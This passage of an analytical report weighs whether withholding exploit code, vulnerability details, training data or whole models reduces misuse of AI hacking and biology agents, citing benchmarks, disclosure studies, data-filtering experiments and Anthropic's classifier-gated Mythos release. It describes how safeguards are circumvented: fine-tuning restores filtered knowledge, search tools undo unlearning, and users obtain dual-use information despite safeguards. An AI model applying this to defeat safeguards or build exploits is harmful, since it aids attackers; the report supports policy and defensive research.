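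The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments through which companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they have identified. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". The chapter counts versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model, so a company cannot test only the version without them. It says at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks. That is far longer than Hugging Face's team needed for its first version, but outsiders will have years after a release.

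The requirement leaves companies to decide how capable the misusers are. In discussing protection against theft, the same chapter describes an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Testing for misuse by a group that capable would take far more work on the framework than Wei and colleagues could do for $36. If a company instead assumed that the misuser was a lone beginner, it might test the model as supplied, but the test would be out of date as soon as someone published a good framework for beginners to download.

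Company policies contain similar language. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, summarises Anthropic's policy as of November 2025. Full evaluations under that policy included "elicitation under attacker scenarios", threat modelling and forecasts. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices align with the EU code.

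Earlier tests fell short of this standard. Wei and colleagues compared seven evaluations of hacking ability, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their models up to spring 2025. Five gave the model several attempts at each task, and Anthropic allowed as many as 30. The evaluators never let the model refine its instructions, train on its own successes or rewrite its workflow. An attacker could do all three cheaply, so the published scores probably underestimated what a determined outsider could achieve.

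Evaluators can narrow the gap by testing a model in several frameworks and reporting the best result, which Gundlach and colleagues recommend when the aim is to find a system's maximum ability. Evaluators also need to repeat the tests after a model's release. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, lists new third-party agent frameworks among the reasons to do so. ARTEX would qualify, since it gave thousands of people a ready-made framework for models that their developers had tested months earlier.

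The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signing the EU's code of practice for these models remains optional. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. DeepSeek, whose models most ARTEX attackers chose, is not on the list.

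## Withholding exploit code and vulnerability details

A programmer can write a new planner for an agent, but somebody has to discover the facts about the flaw it is meant to attack. A 2024 experiment made those facts look like the best thing to withhold. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet fixed. Fourteen of them had CVE entries. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it received the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions.

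The 87% figure includes every flaw that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost about $8.80. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions.

This looked like strong support for withholding information. In the formula for remaining misuse, a fall from 87% to 7% is a 92% reduction. The descriptions also seemed to supply something the model could not work out itself. Without them, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of the five.

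However, the experiment withheld the descriptions from one agent while they remained public in the CVE catalogue. Anyone who ran the agent could look up a description and paste it in, so nearly 100% of attempts would have had a substitute. A reduction close to 92% would have required the catalogue to stop publishing the descriptions too, and administrators need the catalogue to learn which software to update.

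Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disagreed with these conclusions and noted that the small data set consisted mostly of common types of flaw in web software. The agent could also search the web, so a description may have worked partly as a search query that led it to other people's write-ups or exploits. In that case, the gap between 87% and 7% reflects everything published about those flaws, not just the short catalogue descriptions.

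At OpenAI's request, Fang and colleagues left their agent's prompt, about 1,000 tokens of instructions, out of the paper and offered it to people who asked. The rest of the agent was 91 lines of code built on a public library, with no separate planner, so a competent programmer could have written a substitute with little effort. Withholding also limited what Fang and colleagues could learn from other research. Another team's hacking agent seemed to perform much worse than theirs, but that team had not released its details, so they could only guess that the prompt explained the difference.

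### What a description adds

People who find a flaw can choose how much to withhold. They can keep the flaw secret, at least until the supplier has a patch (a corrected version of the software), leaving outsiders to find it independently. They can announce the flaw but withhold technical details, such as where the faulty code is and what triggers it, leaving outsiders to work those out. Or they can publish the details and withhold only the working exploit, leaving outsiders to write their own.

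*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, not the CheckMate researchers) is a benchmark that varies how much an agent knows. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce a proof of concept, which here means an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Such an input proves the flaw is real but does not give an attacker control of anything.

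| Level | What the agent receives | Comparable situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched source code | Nobody has announced the flaw |
| 1 | Also a short description | A typical public announcement |
| 2 | Also the place where the program crashes | A detailed report |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | The supplier has released a fix |

With GPT-4.1, an agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and more at levels 2 and 3. The level 1 descriptions had a median length of only 24 words, so a single sentence more than doubled the success rate. Some of the gain may come from flaws that were in the model's training data. Among the 142 flaws that became public after that data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

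Level 1 is the standard test, and scores on it have risen quickly.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, preview version | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1, in Claude Code | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 version | 76.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.1% |
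| GLM-5.1, in Tencent's framework | 84.0% |

The first two scores come from the original paper, and GPT-5's score covers only 300 of the flaws. A results page also titled *CyberGym* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek published those for its own models and Opus 4.8. Tencent (2026) reported 84.0% for GLM-5.1 in its own framework, which it designed for analysing vulnerabilities. Zhipu AI, the model's developer, had published a score of 68.7% for it in Claude Code. Tencent credits its framework's design for the 15-point difference, but different companies ran the two tests and their set-ups may have differed in other ways.

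The DeepSeek scores matter most for misuse, because attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. DeepSeek doubled its score between the preview and the July release. It has since published the weights of a successor, V4.1-Flash, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

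These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on newly announced flaws. All the flaws in CyberGym became public between 2017 and April 2025, so many of the fixes may be in a 2026 model's training data. The Berkeley team found no significant effect from this on the scores of the 2025 models it checked, but those models solved far fewer tasks.

### The price of a home-made exploit database

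A criminal without access to an exploit database could have an agent build one. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilt working exploits for 428 of 841 CVE entries (51%) from June 2024 to May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. It ran on two OpenAI models whose training data ended before any of these flaws became public.

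That average seems to include the failures, since a success typically cost about $2 and a failure up to $4. The whole collection would then have cost about $2,300, or $5.44 per working exploit. At that average cost per vulnerability, an attacker could try all of the roughly 40,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2025 for about $110,000, though the system would fail on many of them because it needs the software's source code.

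In an older project that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, or nearly ten hours per flaw. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed for an expert, that is about $490 per flaw. The comparison is rough because the Linux flaws were probably harder to reproduce than the average CVE entry. Even so, the substitution cost for an ordinary exploit appears to have fallen from hundreds of dollars to a few dollars, which is negligible for a criminal group and low enough for a student to pay for a few exploits.

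CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, 45% of those in web applications and only 18% of those in desktop programs. It could not operate graphical interfaces, and the researchers stopped each attempt at $5 or 45 minutes. Almost half of the failed attempts reached one of those two limits, so CVE-GENIE would probably have reproduced more flaws with a larger budget or a newer model. But many of the exploits would be worth little to a thief. Some of the flaws, for example, only let an attacker crash a program.

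Ullah and colleagues also tested how much the system depended on each piece of public information. They took 15 flaws it could reliably reproduce, removed parts of the record, and allowed the system three runs each time.

| Information withheld | Exploits rebuilt |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| Security advisories, including any proof of concept | 11 of 15 |
| The patch | 10 of 15 |
| Everything except the short description | 9 of 15 |

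Withholding everything except a short description prevented 40% of the exploits. Runs with less information took longer and cost more. For one flaw, the system needed two attempts and $4.50 to turn the description into a working exploit. These were easy cases, and exploiting harder flaws might depend more on the withheld details.

The main experiment gives mixed evidence on whether withholding exploit code reduces success. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 56% of those with a public proof of concept and 43% of those without one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, withholding the code would have reduced success by about 23% in relative terms. Overall, however, flaws without a proof of concept were reproduced more often than the rest: they made up 54% of the reproduced flaws (231 of 428) but only about 49% of all entries. The true effect could therefore be much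 smaller than 23%, or zero.

Ullah and colleagues published both the system and its exploits because researchers who build defensive tools have few reliable collections of exploits. Anyone who wants these 428 exploits can get them without spending the $2,300.

### Exploits that are still hard to replace

A proof of concept may need much more work to become a usable attack. Operating systems and browsers have defences that can stop a flaw from giving an attacker control, and a full exploit has to get past them. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes a benchmark for this step, built by a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley. It has 898 known flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Successfully Exploit Real-World Vulnerabilities in ExploitGym Benchmark* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced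 full exploits for 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%).

Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym. The two benchmarks contain different flaws, but a gap that large suggests that writing the full exploit is now the difficult part. So if a researcher finds a flaw in a well-defended program and publishes only a proof of concept, many attackers still could not easily produce the full exploit themselves. This may not last, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since that test. Open-weight models are improving too. In a test by the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, and beat GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such tasks as of June 2026.

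Agents also struggle with closed-source software. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested five leading models on 262 compiled programs. Experts had written the software from scratch and kept it private, so no model could have seen the source code. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, fully solved 31.5% of the programs. The tasks involved working out what a program does, which an attacker usually has to do before writing an exploit. Rebuilding a withheld exploit for closed-source software will therefore often cost much more than $5, partly because the supplier also withholds the source code.

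### Secrecy before a patch

Researchers usually withhold details of a new flaw through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier prepares a patch, and the finder publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed. The deadline, commonly 90 days, discourages suppliers from delaying the patch indefinitely. The CyberGym team followed this procedure for 34 new flaws that its agents had found. Anthropic did the same for the many more flaws that Mythos Preview discovered, over 99% of which were still unpatched when the company described its results.

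Keeping a flaw secret before a patch exists protects people who have no other protection. It also forces attackers to find the flaw themselves, which is the most expensive part of the work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search that found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, more than 200 times the cost of rebuilding an exploit in the CVE-GENIE experiment. Part of the difference arises because Linux is a harder target than a typical web application and because the total includes the cost of writing patches. Even so, an attacker probably saves far more by learning that a flaw exists than by receiving exploit code for a flaw that is already public.

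Someone else may find a flaw that a defender keeps secret. When the Berkeley team let agents search 431 projects freely, GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four flaws found by both. If a defender using GPT-4.1 had kept its seven flaws secret, an attacker using GPT-5 would still have found four of them. Seven is a very small sample, and both models ran in the same framework, which probably made their searches more alike than two independent searches would be. But the risk must grow as more people run similar agents on the same popular software. Before such agents existed, a flaw could go unnoticed for years. Nine flaws that the team found by accident had been in the software for an average of 969 days.

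### How a patch reveals the flaw

Once a supplier releases a patch, the technical details of the flaw are hard to keep secret because the patch contains them. The median project in CyberGym has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines in one file. Someone who compares the old and new versions therefore learns roughly where the flaw was and often what kind of check was missing. Attackers have long studied patches this way to target people who had not yet updated.

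The CVE-GENIE results fit this account. The system did slightly worse without the patch than without the advisories, even though some advisories included a proof of concept. When a supplier publishes a patch with a deliberately vague announcement, it withholds a description of the vulnerability, but every customer can use the patch as a substitute. Comparing the patched and unpatched versions takes more skill with closed-source software, because attackers have only the compiled programs.

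Vague announcements can still give customers more time to update. How much more depends on how quickly attackers can analyse the patch. CVE-GENIE took an average of 18 minutes for each exploit it successfully rebuilt, while administrators often need days or weeks to test an update and install it on every machine. Suppliers could respond with faster, more automatic updates, which would protect customers however much attackers know.

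### Attacks before AI agents

Economists and security researchers studied the effects of disclosure long before agents could write exploits. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks spiked after a patch was released for a previously unknown flaw, then gradually declined. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) examined flaws that attackers had exploited in secret and found that attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after the flaws became public. A few capable groups had been using the flaws carefully against chosen targets, and disclosure allowed other attackers to use them too.

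Neither study isolates the effect of publishing details or code, because announcements, patches and exploits tend to appear at around the same time. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closer by comparing flaws that finders had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began earlier, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. The comparison is imperfect because finders may disclose different kinds of flaw in different ways, but it suggests that withholding details mainly delayed attacks, which helps if defenders use the time to install patches.

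The best-known attempt to withdraw a published exploit was in March 2021. On 2 March Microsoft released urgent patches for several flaws that attackers were already using in Exchange, its email server software. Eight days later Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, saying that the flaw it used was recent and under active attack. Some researchers objected that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products but had removed one for a Microsoft product.

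The removal could do little to stop the most capable attackers. On the day Jang posted the code, the security company ESET reported that at least ten hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. The removal might have hindered attackers who could adapt published code but not write their own, the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Other exploits for the same flaws appeared within days, so any benefit was probably brief. But tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched, and even a few days' delay may have spared some of them.

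GitHub then consulted its users and published a new policy in June 2021. The policy explicitly allows dual-use security research, including exploits, but forbids using the site in direct support of attacks that cause technical harm. In rare cases, when an ongoing attack relies on content hosted there, GitHub can restrict it, usually by requiring people to log in and only as a last resort by removing it. The owner can appeal. The translated copy of ARTEX that was still on the site in late November 2026 appears to be the kind of dual-use software this policy protects.

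### What defenders lose

An administrator who knows only that a program has a "serious flaw" cannot easily tell whether a particular server is at risk, because the flaw may affect only one optional feature or certain settings. With more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities a year, organisations cannot treat each one as an emergency, and details help them decide which patches to install first. Security teams also use exploit code to test whether a patch worked and to write rules that detect attacks on machines they cannot update yet.

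Published vulnerability details also help people find faulty patches. While trying to reproduce old flaws for CyberGym, agents found 18 cases in which the original patch had not fully fixed the problem. They could attempt this only because the old flaws had been disclosed.

Agents may even make published details more useful to defenders than to attackers. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. When assigned specific flaws, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The agents that the team built itself were about as good at exploiting flaws as at patching them. Even after defenders write a patch, though, everyone who uses the software still has to install it.

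How much harm secrecy does therefore depends on its timing. Before a patch exists, the details are far more useful to attackers than to most users. Once the patch is out, attackers can recover many of the details from it, so continued secrecy most hurts defenders who lack the time or skill to do the same. This favours keeping the details strictly secret for a limited period, then publishing most of them. Longer secrecy is easiest to justify for full exploits of well-defended or closed-source software, which remain hard to rebuild, and for flaws in devices that their owners can rarely update.

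### Precise facts and broad libraries

In the 2024 experiment, a short description of a flaw raised an agent's success rate from 7% to 87%, but in the laboratory ablations, whole knowledge bases seldom helped agents and sometimes made them worse. These results are compatible because each description covered the exact flaw the agent was trying to exploit. A knowledge base covers thousands of flaws and techniques, nearly all irrelevant to any one target, so the agent first has to find the right entry.

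This explanation fits the one case in the ablations where a knowledge base clearly helped, which involved a tested exploit that exactly matched the target's flaw. Peng and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers of penetration-testing agents prioritize relevance and verified exploits over the size of the knowledge base. For the same reason, withholding a general library of hacking techniques would probably achieve little.

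Precise facts about a target are a better candidate for withholding, but most of them are hard to keep from attackers without also keeping them from defenders. Administrators need to know which versions of a program are vulnerable so they can update them, but an agent can use the same information to attack. An attacker who has identified the software on a server can look up its published flaws in seconds. Outsiders have no general need for facts about one organisation, so a company can avoid revealing which versions it runs. Attackers then have to find out for themselves, although agents such as ARTEX automate much of that work too.

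## Filtering dangerous biology from a model that can still search

A developer can also keep facts out of the model itself by leaving them out of its training data. This is a common safeguard for open-weight models in biology, whose developers cannot monitor or block users after release. But an agent built on a filtered model can still search, so it may find the missing facts through another component.

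### Training a model without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of filtering training data. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others.

The filter started with a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. The strict version discarded every flagged document, including a lot of harmless biology. The researchers used a looser version only in the last stage of training. It passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those labeled as ordinary science. Even the most elaborate filter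 increased training compute by less than 1%.

The researchers tested for weapons knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Such tests are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

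| Model | Threat-related questions, options together | Threat-related questions, options separate | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25%. Filtering removed between two-fifths and half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the answer options were presented together, and most or all of it when they were presented separately. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge.

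These models were small, and even the unfiltered one was mediocre because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set. Larger models may lose more from filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences. Larger models lost more performance on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same.

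O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, hacking would probably be harder to filter out than virology, because hacking relies on much of the programming knowledge that makes a model useful.

### How long the gap lasted

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models that had learned the material and then been treated to suppress it. One such treatment, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Its effect quickly wore off even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia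 articles, which gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

The researchers concede that 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training, is "not a very large amount". They expect good training text to be the harder thing to get, and note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues found that later attempts to restore what filtering removed succeeded at modest cost where suitable data were available.

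Developers may be able to make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and periodically trained the model to do worse on that subject. Retraining the model to match an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as was needed after filtering alone. The model had only a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for large models.

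Someone who wants the knowledge filtered out of one model can also switch to an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability, if one exists. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

### Looking up what the model never learned

A fact can reach a model's answer either from its weights or from the text in its context, which includes any search results.

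O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the researchers put the abstract in the context, as a search tool might, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read them in a text.

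Circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use dangerous information it was given to read, a protection that filtering lacks. But no safeguard, alone or combined with others, held up when the model was both trained further and given such information.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the same effect using harmless topics. They used a technique called unlearning to suppress what a small open-weight model had learned about certain public figures. They then asked the model about those people, with and without tools such as web search. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply.

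| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |

Unlearning lowered the score by 23% without tools but only 8% with them. The treated model with tools also scored higher than the original model without them. A developer who tested the model only without tools would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect of unlearning on an agent.

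Chen and colleagues then trained the model not to look for the forgotten subjects, which lowered the score with tools to 47.5. That may suit a company that has to remove private information from its own product. It is less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because the training happens after the knowledge is in the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues found such methods much easier to undo than filtering.

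Trained knowledge and retrieval are thus substitutes, because an agent can get the same facts from either. Filtering the training data reduces misuse only if those facts are hard to find elsewhere. Hiding documents or removing the search tool helps only if available models have not already learned what the documents contain. Such prior learning may be partly why deleting a knowledge base made so little difference to the hacking agents in the ablations. An outsider who loses one search service can also usually rent another.

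A model can look up material it was never trained on, and a company that hosts its model can use this to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train the model on filtered data, keep the dual-use material in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. A vetted virologist would get full answers, but anyone else would be using a model that had never learned the subject. This works only for material that untrusted users cannot find elsewhere.

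### When searching is a poor substitute

The open-book test included the right page in the model's prompt. A real agent has to find the information itself, which may be impossible if it is not public and difficult if it is scattered across many sources.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much search agents depend on what their models already know. Each of its 335 questions relies on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, a similar but older benchmark, although the two required about the same effort from people.

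The agents' search records help explain the drop. More than half of their queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from leads in the pages it had retrieved. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time. In another test, the researchers removed all the documents that supported the right answers but left the search tool running. The average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search, so searching without those documents often led a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

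What a model learns in training can therefore help it search as well as substitute for searching. A model without the basic vocabulary of a subject may not know what to search for or which results matter. Filtering could then weaken an agent even when every missing fact is on the web, particularly if the answer has to be assembled from several papers. This is an inference, because the benchmark's questions cover topics such as films, sports and earthquakes, and none of its models had gone through a filter like O'Brien and colleagues'. The effect would be smaller for an expert, who can supply the search terms the model lacks, than for a beginner.

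### People with AI against people with only the internet

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Two trials compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet. Their results differed greatly, largely because one trial took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

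Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and worked either with AI or without it. Participants were about four times as accurate with AI as without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9 times). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also attempted, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet.

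The participants knew which condition they were in, and some found a few of the questions online, but these problems don't easily explain so large a gap. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practised users might have gained even more. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was larger. In summer 2025 the team randomly assigned 153 novices to the internet alone or to the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a dual-use procedure. Four of the 77 people with AI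 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

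Practical skill probably explains much of the difference between the trials. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text does not. Neither a model's trained knowledge nor search results can fully replace practice. If a harm requires laboratory work, an attacker also needs this skill, and filtering a model does not make it harder to acquire.

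These were mid-2025 models, and current ones may explain laboratory work better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because their participants had no specialised biology agents or automated laboratory equipment.

The trials also cannot show how much filtering would help. In the computer-based trial, searching by hand was clearly a poor substitute for a model, but the model may have helped more through reasoning and explanation than through hazardous facts. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would give a novice much of the same help. Testing this would require a third group with internet access and a filtered model of equal general ability.

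### Evo 2 and patterns that nobody can look up

Filtering may work better when the missing knowledge is not a set of facts. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, is trained on DNA instead of text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes training it on 9.3 trillion units of DNA from all forms of life. The developers published the weights, code and training data, but excluded from that data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

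The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores help predict how a mutation will affect a protein in many other organisms, but Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the scores and laboratory measurements for proteins from viruses that infect humans.

A language model that lacks a fact may need only one passage that states it. Evo 2 lacks patterns that run through large numbers of genomes, and no web page states them in a form an agent could paste into an answer. Search is therefore a poor substitute for these patterns, and the closest substitute is the excluded data itself. Researchers who study the excluded viruses for good reasons, such as designing vaccines, also lose the model's help.

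### Controlling access to the data

Some researchers therefore want to restrict the data itself. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms.

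The proposal recommends trusted research environments, which health researchers already use for patient records, for the most sensitive levels of data. Approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there too, because its weights would contain some of the hazardous knowledge. For data that researchers can download, the proposal relies on measures such as access logs, download limits and hidden marks that help trace a leak. Making marks that survive editing is still technically difficult.

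Restricting data at the source blocks both branches of the attack tree. If a dataset never becomes public, developers cannot train open models on it, agents cannot retrieve it, and nobody can use it to retrain a filtered model. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that data controls could make it safer to release models openly. A companion proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), recommends similar tiers of access for the tools themselves, with checks on who uses them.

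Copies of data that are already public cannot be recalled, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on newly created data. An outsider who wanted a restricted dataset would have to steal it, find a laboratory that had published something similar, or repeat the experiments. Repeating the experiments takes equipment and practical skill, so the dataset is likely to be far harder to replace than a planner or a web search.

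The proposal assumes that a dangerous ability requires closely related data, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread or survive, without the experimental measurements that the upper levels would protect. If models can work out enough from data that remain open, the levels will need redrawing.

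How much the restrictions hinder legitimate research depends on how narrow they are. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that keeping large amounts of biological data out of AI training would be impractical and would probably hinder research. The five-level proposal is much narrower. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with a co-author of the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1%.

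That small share could matter a lot in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone would have to decide that an outbreak was significant, and scientists need the data most urgently before that is clear.

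## Claude Mythos: withholding the model itself

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, whereas filtering leaves some knowledge out of a model that anyone can download. Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at hacking, and only organisations that Anthropic selected could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Very few companies can build such a model, so if withholding one component can reduce misuse anywhere in cybersecurity, it should do so here.

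### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic at the launch on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Participants can use the model only through a hosted service.

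Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models before long and wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first.

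The full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users on 9 June. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an assessment by the security firm CovertSwarm, the two run on the same underlying model and differ only in what they permit. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request seems to involve hacking, hazardous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 95% of sessions never trigger this switch. The cybersecurity classifier is deliberately broad, covering scouting a target and moving between machines as well as writing exploits (The Hacker News, 2026).

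So from June onwards Anthropic withheld one use of the model, and the protection depended on the classifiers recognising that use. The classifiers performed well in an internal test, but nobody in that test tried to evade them. After other tests in which people did try, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

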